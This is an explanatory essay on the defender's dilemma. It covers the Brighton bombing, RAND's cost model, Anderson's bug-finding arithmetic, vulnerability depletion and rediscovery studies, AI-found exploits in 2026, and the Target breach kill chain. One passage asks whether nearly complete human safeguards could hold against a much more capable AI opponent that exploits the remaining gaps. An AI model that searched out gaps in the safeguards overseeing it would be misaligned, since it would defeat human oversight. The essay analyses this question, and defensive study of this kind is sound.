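# Attackers, defenders and the cost of small remaining flaws in near-complete defenses

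## The claim that an attacker needs only one flaw

The defender's dilemma is the claim that an attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender must cover every one. For example, a burglar needs only one unlocked window, so a householder has to check them all. The claim is common in computer security, and people also apply it to counter-terrorism and military defense.

If an attacker needs only one flaw, a defense that is 99.9% complete may be worth little, and almost no real defense is complete. Engineers test software for years and still ship it with bugs. A filter that stops 999 attacks in 1,000 lets one through. The residual gap is the part of a defense or solution that is still wrong or uncovered after the defender has done nearly everything. An opponent who searches for it might gain as much from a small gap as from a large one. Whether a small gap is that damaging depends on several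 things that the claim leaves out, and they differ a good deal between, say, a poker program and a missile shield.

### Where the claim comes from

The most famous version comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), the armed group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 an IRA bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and much of her cabinet were staying for their party's conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher was unhurt. The IRA told the British government afterwards, in a statement reprinted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), that "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always".

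The gap in security at Brighton was easy to describe after the bomb went off. Patrick Magee, the bomber, had hidden the device behind a bath panel on the sixth floor more than three weeks earlier. A police dog and its handler searched Thatcher's suite and other rooms on the first floor, but nothing above. The day after the bombing, the *Financial Times* article *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984) reported that Roger Birch, the chief constable of Sussex, conceded that the bombers had found a gap in his precautions. He had planned mainly for an expected protest by striking miners. Birch also said total security at a conference hotel was impossible in a democratic society, because police could not search everyone going in and out and even a small amount of explosive does great damage.

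The IRA's line is about repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the target survives 20 attempts with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the attacker can make 20 attempts. The Brighton bombing took about two years of planning, including scouting trips to the 1982 and 1983 conferences, and Magee went to prison for it.

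The phrase "defender's dilemma" was in print in computer security by 2002. O'Reilly's contents list for *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press manual for programmers published that December, includes the heading "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma", followed by four principles. The first is that the defender must defend all points while the attacker can choose the weakest. The others are that the defender can prepare only for known attacks, must stay alert all the time, and has to play by the rules. Only the first is the defender's dilemma in the sense used here, because a defender could have the other three handicaps without a single missed flaw being enough for an attack to succeed.

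The phrase later became the title of a report from RAND, an American research organization. For Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015), in *The Defender's Dilemma*, the starting point was that a hacker's success often depends on finding a hole that the defenders do not know about or are not watching. The researchers interviewed 18 chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting their organizations' computers, and most of them thought that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. (The sample was small and came through informal contacts, so it shows a mood in the profession and not much more.)

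The report's own analysis is less gloomy than its title. Libicki and colleagues treat security as a matter of cost: the aim is to minimize spending on defense plus the expected losses from attacks, and an organization that spends a dollar to save 99 cents is working against its own interest. By that standard a sensible defender leaves some gaps open on purpose. Their model gives an organization an external hardness, call it *e*, which is the chance that it keeps an attacker from gaining a foothold, and an internal hardness, *i*, which is the chance that it keeps a foothold from turning into a serious compromise. With value *V* at risk, the expected loss comes to

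(1 − *e*) × (1 − *i*) × *V*.

If both hardnesses are 0.9, the organization expects to lose 1% of what it has at risk. Halving either gap halves the expected loss. In this model, a small gap means a small loss, which is close to the opposite of the dilemma. This result depends on where *e* comes from and on who is attacking. The researchers make an exception for an organization facing a determined state intelligence service. Such an organization needs nearly impenetrable systems to be secure.

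The claim is still in use. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, applies it to AI agents that write code and change security settings. Dykstra argues that both sides have incomplete knowledge, but the defender is uncertain about the whole system, while the attacker has to resolve uncertainty about only one path. Dykstra adds that honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract intruders, reverse the imbalance locally, because there the attacker is the one harmed by not knowing enough.

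### Average cases, worst cases and a filter that is 99.9% complete

Much of the disagreement about near-complete defenses comes from measuring performance in two different ways. Average-case performance is how well a system does on inputs or against opponents drawn from an ordinary distribution. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the input or against the opponent it handles worst.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Quicksort is usually faster than merge sort. It takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n* log *n* on an ordinary list of *n* items, but on an unlucky list the number grows as *n*². For a million items, that is about 20 million steps in the ordinary case and a trillion in the unlucky one. A programmer sorting customer records may never meet an unlucky list, but one who sorts data sent by strangers over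 the internet has to worry that someone will deliberately construct such a list and stall the machine.

The optimality gap is the difference between the value a strategy or solution achieves and the best achievable value. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. By 2007, a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Closing that gap could take an enormous amount of computation, but nobody is trying to exploit it, so its only effect is a slightly longer trip.

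Now take a defense that does have an opponent, a filter that fails on 1 input in 1,000. If 1,000 inputs arrive at random, the filter handles all of them correctly with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. It therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once, and the average number of failures is one. The same calculation applies to an office network of 1,000 computers, each with an independent 99.9% chance of repelling an attack. Libicki and colleagues argue, without the numbers, that if enough machines connect to the outside world, somebody can probably break into at least one, even though any particular machine is likely to resist attack. A large organization with good software can therefore still have a low *e*.

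An attacker with a copy of the filter can privately test inputs until one gets through. Guessing takes about 1,000 tries on average to find such an input, and about 4,600 tries give a 99% chance of finding one. The attacker can then submit that input repeatedly and succeed every time, whereas the random crowd gets through about once in 1,000 uses. The same filter therefore has an average-case failure rate of 0.1% and a worst-case failure rate of 100%.

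Suppose the defender improves the filter so that it fails on 1 input in 10,000, and random failures fall by a factor of ten. The attacker must then spend ten times as much time, money or computation to find a usable flaw, but only once, and the rest of the attack goes as before. The improvement hardly matters to the attacker if each try costs a fraction of a cent, but it may well end the attack if each try costs a million dollars.

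This simple example assumes that the attacker can test privately and that the flaw stays open. An attacker who has to test against the live system and gets locked out after ten tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If the defender notices each success and blocks that input at once, the attacker has to search afresh every time and does no better than the crowd. The example also assumes blind guessing, which real attackers rarely do. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defense in place and chooses inputs to defeat it, may need far fewer than 1,000 tries.

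### Why the question arises in debates about AI

A version of the same question comes up in arguments about the limits of very capable AI. Many practical problems, including the travelling salesman problem, are NP-hard. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that always finds the exact answer in a manageable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Ten stops can be visited in more than 3 million orders, and fifteen in more than a trillion. The essay *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* concludes that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with some ordinary tasks, such as seating plans for weddings. The writer Ramez Naam had used a related argument against the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself. He argued that if designing better minds gets steeply harder, each round of improvement yields less than the last.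 One reply is that near-optimal answers are good enough. A commenter on the NP-hardness essay noted that an AI packing a suitcase can call a standard solver and accept such an answer, and the essay's author agreed that complexity is only a soft limit, and only in some circumstances.

Gwern makes that reply too, and adds that small advantages on a task can have large consequences when there are rivals. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. If profits in the shipping industry are only a few percent of revenue, a company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes gains a major advantage. In chess, the 2016 version of the program Komodo had a rating 476 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. Under the standard rating formula, that gap gives the program an expected score of about 94% per game. If that score is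 treated as the chance of winning each game, the program has about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. From such examples, *Complexity no Bar to AI* concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

This leaves open whether an opponent can turn any nonzero gap into a loss. Gwern's examples involve a rival who is somewhat better in general. Komodo would beat Carlsen by choosing better moves throughout the game, without needing to find a position that Carlsen always misplays. A delivery firm whose routes are 0.05% too long spends about 0.05% more on mileage, however clever its competitors are, though very thin margins could make the difference matter more. In some games, even a perfect opponent can win only a small, fixed amount on average from a small error. If opponents could always turn a gap into a loss, near-optimal answers would suffice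 only for an agent with no stronger adversary, and a nearly complete human safeguard would offer little protection against a much more capable AI. Neither conclusion follows if opponents usually cannot do this.

### Four questions to put to each case

The filter example can favor either the attacker or the defender depending on details, so arguing about the dilemma in general is of limited use. Those details can be identified with four questions.

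Defenders usually have some ordinary measure of the remaining gap, such as an error rate on typical inputs, the share of attacks stopped, or the distance from the best achievable score. These measures are useful, but a defense that fails on 0.1% of typical inputs can still fail 100% of the time when an attacker chooses the inputs.

Libicki and colleagues stress that hackers respond to incentives like other people, and may leave a system alone if breaking into it takes more effort than it returns. They recall the old joke that to be safe from a bear, you only have to outrun the other people running from it, but they are unsure how far it applies. It fits an attacker who tries many systems and works only on those that seem easy to break into, but it fits badly if the attacker wants something that only one organization has.

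The effect of a single success also varies. One success at Brighton could have killed most of a government, whereas a single foothold in the RAND model yields nothing unless the attacker can also get past the internal defenses. Libicki and colleagues believe that hackers generally gain much less than their victims lose, so an attack can be ruinous for the victim and still barely worth the attacker's effort.

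The last question is whether a repair removes the flaw for good. Some fixes do, but attackers find ways around others, which delay them only briefly. The RAND model covers ten years and 30 security tools. Attackers can learn to evade some of these tools, such as those that try to pick out the signs of an attack from background noise, but not others, such as better management of how an organization configures its machines. Only one of the dozen most useful tools in the tenth year was evadable, and it had entered the model that year.

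## Bugs in large software: how far more testing helps the defender

Large programs are the standard example of the defender's dilemma because they contain bugs and nobody knows where all of them are. Some of these bugs are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to get past a system's protections. Attackers and defenders both spend hours searching for them, so the time the search takes each side can be compared.

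### Paddy and Brian

The best-known comparison is in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) by Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge. He imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of a billion hours. A tester trying things at random would therefore take a billion hours on average to find any particular bug.

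Paddy works for the IRA and wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian works for the army and has to learn of each bug before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, and he benefits from 10,000,000 hours of testing a year, 10,000 times as many as Paddy.

Any bug will do for Paddy. If the software has a million bugs and each turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing, one of them turns up about every 1,000 hours (1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000). Paddy tests for about 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug a year.

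Brian needs to find the bug that Paddy found. A year of his testing covers 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 1%, of the average time one bug takes to appear, so he has about a 1% chance of having found it. Over all million bugs, he finds about 10,000.

In the paper, Brian instead finds 100,000 bugs in the year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. Both figures are ten times too high for the inputs, and would be correct if Brian had 100,000,000 hours a year. The error makes Anderson's argument look weaker than it is. He wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. On the corrected figures, after ten years Brian has only about a 10% chance of having found any given one of Paddy's ten bugs, and less than one chance in a billion of having found them all.

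The more bugs there are, the more testing Brian has to do relative to Paddy. If there are *N* bugs that are equally hard to find, an attacker who will take any of them needs only 1/*N* of the time it takes to find a particular one. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, but with a million bugs he would have to do about a million times as much. For a 90% chance of finding Paddy's bug, he would need 2.3 billion hours, or 230 years at his current rate. Removing 10,000 of the million bugs would only lengthen Paddy's average search from 1,000 hours to 1,010.

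An obvious objection is that most bugs are harmless. Anderson considered the case where only 1% matter for security:

| | Every bug usable | 1% of bugs usable |
|---|---|---|
| Usable bugs | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Average search for an attacker | 1,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Usable bugs Brian finds in a year | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Chance that Brian knows the attacker's bug | about 1% | about 1% |
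| Brian's yearly hours per hour of the attacker's search | 10,000 | 100 |

Anderson thought this made only a slight difference, because Paddy could recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other groups. Brian would still do 100 times as much work as all of them together and miss their bug 99 times in 100. That seems right for a well-organized enemy. But if Paddy works alone, his search now takes 100 years, and he may well give up. The longer search helps the defender a lot, even though his chance of catching any particular bug has not changed.

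Anderson saw two other solutions, both of which remove bugs in bulk. If half of the critical bugs are the same kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate all of those errors at once. Designers could also make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find every bug in it. He did not expect companies to do that soon, because it would make applications harder to write and drive developers to other platforms.

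### Why testing pays off slowly

Real bugs are not equally hard to find. Some appear within ten minutes of testing, and others may never appear at all. Models of reliability growth describe how a program's failure rate falls as testers find and remove bugs of such different kinds. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, applied one of these models to security. Suppose that bug *i* turns up at an average rate of *E*ᵢ per hour of testing. It then survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*), and the rate at which people run into any surviving bug is

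*E*(*t*) = Σ *E*ᵢ e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with.

After *t* hours, testers have probably found the bugs that appear much more often than once in *t* hours, and the much rarer ones hardly ever show up. Most failures therefore come from bugs whose MTBF is near *t*. If there are about as many bugs with an MTBF between 1,000 and 10,000 hours as between 10,000 and 100,000, and so on up the scale, the total failure rate comes to *K*/*t*. Anderson derives this pattern in an appendix, using an argument from statistical physics. The derivation assumes that developers fix each bug as soon as somebody finds it and never introduce new ones.

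Engineers had already seen the pattern in practice. A study of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s found that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it can run for 100,000 hours between failures.

In this model, testing helps the defender more than it helps Brian. An attacker who spends *A* hours on software that has already had *t* hours of testing and repair should find about *K* × *A*/*t* bugs, provided *A* is small beside *t*. If the software has had ten times as much testing, the attacker should find one tenth as many bugs. Returns diminish quickly, however, because each further tenfold reduction takes nine times as many hours as all the work so far. The model describes the average rate of discovery, so an attacker can still succeed with a single lucky find after the defender has cut that rate a hundredfold.

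Anderson used the model to settle an old argument among programmers over whether publishing source code helps defenders or attackers find bugs. Suppose that keeping the code closed makes every bug λ times harder to find. An hour of an attacker's time then counts as only 1/λ of an effective hour of search. But the defender's testers were slowed by the same factor, so they removed fewer bugs, and each effective hour of search is λ times as likely to find one. The two factors of λ cancel, so the attacker finds bugs at the same rate as with open code, *K*/*t*, and under ideal conditions openness helps attack and defense equally. If λ is seven, for example, a bug that used to take ten minutes to find now takes over an hour, but 10,000 hours of testing still produce a system that runs for about 10,000 hours between failures.

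Anderson repeats in the same paper that a large number of rare bugs still favors the attacker. Real conditions also differ from the ideal in ways that can help one side. IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team gave one vendor nine months to repair a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. An enemy government may also put far more work into a dull component, such as the software that runs smartcard readers, than volunteers will.

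### Whether the bugs run out

If a program has 10,000 flaws that attackers could use, defenders have little hope of finding them all, but if it has 100, a few years of work might be enough. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, but researchers can check whether reports of flaws in an old piece of software become rarer as people fix what they find.

Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for such a decline and found no clear one. He used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to examine Windows NT 4.0 (111 known flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). For each system, he counted discoveries per quarter after its release and fitted a straight line. None of the four slopes differed reliably from zero, and the slope for Windows NT was slightly positive. He then grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the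 year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a reliable decline.

Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is a weaker claim than saying the rate is constant. With 39 reports spread over a few years, random variation could hide even a fairly steep decline. ICAT's records of when each flaw entered the code were also poor, and Rescorla thought most such errors would make depletion look faster than it was.

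Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter suspected that better data would give a different answer. For *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), they studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and dated each flaw by going through the change history by hand. They found 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 of which had been in the code since before that period. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Using a reliability growth model, they estimated that the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end.

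Under the same model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws. That implies a total of about 130, with some 40 still hidden, far fewer than the 10,000 in Anderson's milder case. Size explains only a little of the difference, since the OpenBSD code had about 10 million lines and Anderson's Windows about 35 million. If the estimate is roughly right, finding nearly all the flaws in the old OpenBSD code was at least conceivable.

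The 130 is probably a minimum, because it extrapolates from flaws that people found with the skills and tools of the time. A new tool could expose flaws they would never have noticed. Only one of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried fitted the data acceptably. Ozment's earlier analysis, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), had predicted that depletion would start sooner and go faster than the larger data set later showed. Depletion was slow in any case, as half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found.

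No one recorded how hard people were looking for flaws, either. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in reports can therefore mean either that flaws have become scarce or that people have moved on to other work.

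A longer record supports depletion, though only in old code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added nine years of Firefox, with 1,630. Known flaws per line of code fell over time in both, but new code was not reliably safer than code written years before. In one OpenBSD release the density rose, partly because new code introduced nine flaws.

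Shi and colleagues also estimated how many undiscovered flaws existed at a given date by counting those found later. The average was about 4 per million lines of code in OpenBSD and 46 in Firefox. The true numbers must be higher, because some flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended. Firefox flaws had a shorter median lifetime, however, at 308 days compared with 477 for OpenBSD. Firefox's large user base and frequent test versions probably help expose them. Defenders therefore do seem to run out of flaws to find in code that doesn't change, but very few programs stay the same.

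### How often two searchers find the same flaw

How often independent searchers find the same flaws also indicates how many there are. Two people should often find the same ones if there are few, but almost never if there are a million, which is why Brian has so rarely found the bug that Paddy found.

Soon after Rescorla's paper appeared, the programmer Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. The best data came more than a decade later from RAND. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) analyzed 207 exploits (working methods of using a vulnerability) and the flaws behind them. The flaws were zero-days, meaning that the software's makers did not yet know about them. The exploits spanned 2002 to 2016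 and came from a private research group, which RAND code-named BUSBY and treated as a stand-in for a nation-state.

RAND measured how often somebody else found and published a flaw that BUSBY was holding. This happened to 0.87% of the flaws in a typical 90-day period, 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. A flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years.

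If flaws last 6.9 years on average and the risk of disclosure is steady, about 13% would become public each year, more than twice the 5.7% that RAND reported. The two figures need not agree, because the 5.7% is a median over many one-year periods and the average life comes from a fitted survival curve. But the true yearly risk may well be higher than 5.7%. Both rates are of the same order as Brian's chances. The 5.7% lies between the 1% that his inputs imply and the 10% that Anderson printed, and 13% is a little above Anderson's figure. At either rate, a year of searching by everyone on the public side did not find most of one group's secret flaws.

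An important limitation of the RAND study is that it compared one private collection of flaws with public knowledge. A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret wants to know if its enemies have it too, and enemies do not publish their collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point, and adds that the data set is small and may be unusual.

Rescorla had worked out why the rediscovery rate matters so much. Publishing a flaw along with its patch alerts every attacker to it, and some users will be slow to install the patch. Keeping quiet avoids those attacks unless a malicious searcher finds the flaw independently. Let *p* be the chance of that, *C*priv the damage such a searcher does in secret, and *C*pub the damage that follows publication. Disclosure then reduces the expected damage only if

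*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If *p* is 5.7%, disclosure is worthwhile only if secret exploitation does more than 16 times as much damage as public exploitation, but if *p* is 40%, one and a half times is enough. The case for hunting for bugs and publishing them therefore depends heavily on how far ahead one looks and on whether users install patches.

### AI on both sides in 2026

All of these studies predate AI systems that could search code well. By 2026 both defenders and attackers had such systems. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reported figures that Google's threat researchers published on 30 September. People disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. The 2026 count is equivalent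 to about 210 a year, two thirds more than in 2025.

Attackers still use only a small share of flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted more than 67,000 new entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities by September, so the 141 that attackers used come to about 0.2%. Some exploitation goes unseen, but even ten times as many would be only 2%. Most published flaws are evidently not worth attacking, or are in products that few people use. The new finds are not all trivial, though. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that flaws found by AI were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine.

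Attackers have also started to use AI to produce exploits for flaws that nobody else knows about. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks its own discovery of the flaw may have prevented that. But according to Greig, Google's researchers attribute the rise in 2026 mainly to the rapid exploitation of dangerous flaws that were already public. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI tools study patches and announcements than to look for new flaws.

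In one case, an AI agent built by the firm Hacktron AI found, without human direction, a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a company that sells tools for controlling access to computers. Within four days of the public announcement, Google saw a group of attackers exploiting the flaw, and within seven days five more groups were doing the same. The attackers went on to steal data and install further malicious software. The defenders' AI had found the bug first, but attackers still broke into systems that users had not yet patched.

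Sometimes attackers may not need to wait for the announcement. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for OCaml, a programming language with a mature codebase. While handling a security problem in open-source software, Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could locate the flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about. He could therefore "have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available". Open-source projects usually handle a serious flaw under embargo, meaning a few people prepare the repair in private before anyone announces it. Schneier also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who commented that such fast discovery appears incompatible with current embargo practices.

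This is one person's experience with one flaw, and Madhavapeddy knows the code far better than most attackers would. A reader commenting on Schneier's post cited an industry report in which exploitation began, on average, seven days before the patch came out.

### Running out of bugs, or running behind on patches

Anderson's argument about openness suggests that an AI tool that makes everyone's search for flaws ten times faster would have much the same effect as opening the source code of every program at once. In the long run, the attackers' and defenders' gains should cancel out. But defenders tested existing software with slower tools, so when the new tool arrives, an attacker immediately finds ten times as many flaws per hour as before. If defenders have already spent *t* hours testing a program, they need another 0.9*t* hours with the new tool to bring the attacker's rate back to where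 it was. For an old program, that means repeating nearly all the testing it has ever had, although machines can do much of it in parallel.

In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), Google Cloud's chief operating officer, predicts that developers will eventually build AI bug finding into the way they write software, and that code will then be harder to exploit than ever. Until then, he sees a critical window of risk. The OpenBSD and Firefox data give some support to his optimism, because they suggest that old code contains a limited number of flaws and that people do work through them. Defenders can also run the tool before release, when attackers have no copy of the program to search. If the supply of flaws really is small, the outcome could be better than a return to the old balance, because the *K*/*t* rule stops applying once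 only a handful are left.

The reliability model assumes that a bug disappears as soon as somebody finds it, but in practice a developer has to write a patch and then millions of users have to install it. Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would start deleting them unread, which seems more plausible now that there are more than 10,000 disclosures a month. Installing a patch often takes much longer than writing it. Shi and colleagues found that a patch for Firefox was nearly always available by the time a flaw became public, whereas Rescorla noted in 2004 that substantial numbers of machines stayed vulnerable for months after a patch came out.

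The 2026 figures favor the view that patching is now the bottleneck. If most of the growth in exploitation comes from flaws that are already public, finding more flaws will not stop it, and every new patch gives attackers something else to study. Installing patches faster would help immediately. The figures don't rule out defenders eventually exhausting the supply of flaws. Disclosures may have doubled because defenders are clearing a finite backlog, or because better tools are finding more flaws in a practically endless supply.

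Another reader of Schneier's blog asked how long a project would have to work only on security fixes before AI models stopped finding exploits faster than its maintainers could fix them. The reader noted that the right response would be very different if the answer were one to three years than if it were never in the foreseeable future. Nobody has published a good estimate. A useful test would be to run the same models on the same unchanged code every month, with the same amount of computation, and see whether they find less each time.

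More testing will probably help some projects more than others. A company like Google can pay to find and fix bugs, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. According to a comment summarizing Madhavapeddy's note, small maintainers do not yet have access to the strongest models, and he was making do with his own Claude and DeepSeek. He proposed that open-source projects prepare fixes in private and release new versions continuously, while network operators block attacks on flaws that users have not yet patched.

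## The 2013 Target breach: many ways in and many chances to detect

A software flaw often gives an attacker access to only one computer at the edge of a network. The money or secrets are usually elsewhere, and the attacker has to reach them before anybody notices. The 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target shows how much can depend on the defenses inside the network, called internal hardness in the RAND model.

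### From a refrigeration contractor to the cash registers

The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and outside experts' analyses, because Target had not finished its own investigation. Parts of the account are therefore informed guesses.

The attackers got in through a supplier, Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that could log in to Target's network to send bills and manage projects. At least two months before the breach, the attackers reportedly sent Fazio emails carrying malware (malicious software) and stole its login details. Fazio reportedly relied on a free anti-malware program that was meant for home users and gave no real-time protection.

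The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November. Fazio probably had access only to a billing system, and the Senate staff could not establish how the attackers got from there to the cash registers. Between 15 and 28 November, the attackers put card-stealing malware on a small number of registers, and by 30 November it was on most of Target's registers. Criminals sold the basic version of the malware for about $2,000. An expert at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", but a Homeland Security official told Congress that it was incredibly sophisticated.

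Target's security software detected the intrusion several times. Around 28 November, its antivirus program flagged malicious behavior on a server. On 30 November the attackers installed a second kind of malware on that server to send the stolen data out of the network, and a detection system made by the firm FireEye raised an urgent alert. It raised more when the attackers updated the malware on 2 and 3 December. The FireEye system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to, and the team did not react to the alerts. Data started leaving the network on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert, and continued to leave for about two weeks. Target learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on 12 December and removed the malware from nearly all its registers three days later.

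The attackers took the details of 40 million payment cards and the names, addresses or phone numbers of up to 70 million customers. The Senate staff added these figures to get as many as 110 million victims. But Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), told the committee in *Written Testimony* that at least 12 million people were in both groups, so the total is at most 98 million. The breach had cost Target $252 million by the end of 2014, according to the law firm Mintz (2015). Ayers (2015) reported in *Target says SEC will not pursue enforcement action over data breach* that the cost had reached $264 million by August 2015, and that Target expected insurers to cover $90 million of it. The $264 million is more than 100,000 times the price of the malware, though the attackers had other costs and nobody knows how much they earned.

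The breach fits the defender's dilemma well. Target had firewalls, malware detection and tools to prevent data loss, and in September 2013 assessors had certified that it met about 300 requirements of the payment card industry. The attackers needed only one careless supplier to get around these defenses. But the Senate staff also listed points where Target could have stopped the attack. It could have required suppliers to give a second proof of identity, kept the billing system properly apart from the registers, let only approved programs run on the registers, or followed up the alerts. Any one of these measures might have been enough, which reverses the defender's dilemma because the attackers had to avoid being stopped at every point.

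### The intruder's dilemma

*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) describes the reverse claim, the intruder's dilemma, in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. Bejtlich did not deny the ordinary dilemma, and he agreed that on most networks a foothold soon leads to everything else. But an intruder who takes over more computers leaves more signs, so somebody is more likely to notice a big incident than a small one. The weak point of this argument, as Bejtlich acknowledged, is that detection depends on how much the security team can see, which may not be much because the team usually doesn't own the computers it has to watch.

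Bianco (2021) argues in *Five Lies and a Truth* that the defender's dilemma is misleading because it describes only the moment of entry. An attack takes time and has many steps, all of which the attacker has to get right, while the defender only has to detect one. Bianco gave this talk while working as a principal security engineer at Target, eight years after the breach. He thinks the idea of the dilemma leads organizations to waste money and demoralizes their defenders.

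Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* makes a similar argument in terms of cost, much as Libicki and colleagues do. On this view, defenders are winning as long as finding a flaw and using it unnoticed costs more than the attacker could gain. Many measures are therefore worthwhile even though they fix no bugs. For example, isolating one part of a program from the rest forces an attacker to find a second flaw, and monitoring forces the attacker to work slowly and make no mistakes. Gaynor warns that defenders who reason this way can easily overrate their own detection or underrate their enemies, and that a defense planned for amateurs will fail against Russian military intelligence.

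The idea owes much of its influence to a 2011 paper from the defense company Lockheed Martin, which the Senate staff used as the framework for their analysis. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The intruder researches the target, prepares the malware, delivers it, gets it to run, installs a lasting foothold, opens a channel for remote control, and finally pursues his goal, such as copying data. Blocking any one stage stops the attack. Contrary to conventional wisdom, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin concluded that such attackers "have no inherent advantage over defenders".

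They also answered the IRA's point about repeated attempts. New tools are expensive, so an attacker who tries again usually reuses some old ones, and a defender who has studied the last attempt can recognize them. In their illustration, one group attacks three times in seven months. On the first attempt, the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. Three months later, the group reuses the exploit with a new delivery method that gets past the older defenses, but another layer stops the attack. By the third attempt, the defenders have protection at nearly every stage.

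In the earlier example of 20 attempts at 10% each, the attacker had an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender learns enough from each failure to halve the chance of success on the next attempt, the attacker's overall chance falls to about 19%, even with unlimited attempts. But an attacker who can start afresh each time still has an 88% chance over 20 attempts.

### What seven chances to detect are worth

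Suppose a defender has a 20% chance of detecting an intruder at each of the seven stages, and the stages are independent. The intruder then has a 0.8^7, or about 21%, chance of escaping notice, so the defender has about a 79% chance of detecting the intruder at least once. Raising the chance at each stage from 20% to 28% would raise the overall chance to about 90%. A defender in this position can benefit from improving almost any part of the system.

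Counting every stage may overstate the defender's chances to detect an intruder. In the Target breach, most of the first three stages took place outside Target's systems, on the open internet, on the attackers' own computers and in Fazio's email. With only four stages left, 41% of intruders would escape detection.

The calculation also assumes that the detectors fail independently. Suppose instead that half of all intruders use familiar methods, which the monitoring detects 40% of the time at each stage, and the other half use methods that it never detects. The average chance of detection at each stage is still 20%. The monitoring catches nearly all of the first group but none of the second, so 51% of intruders escape. More detectors of the same kind would hardly help. In the extreme case, where all seven detectors succeed or fail together, they catch no more intruders than one would.

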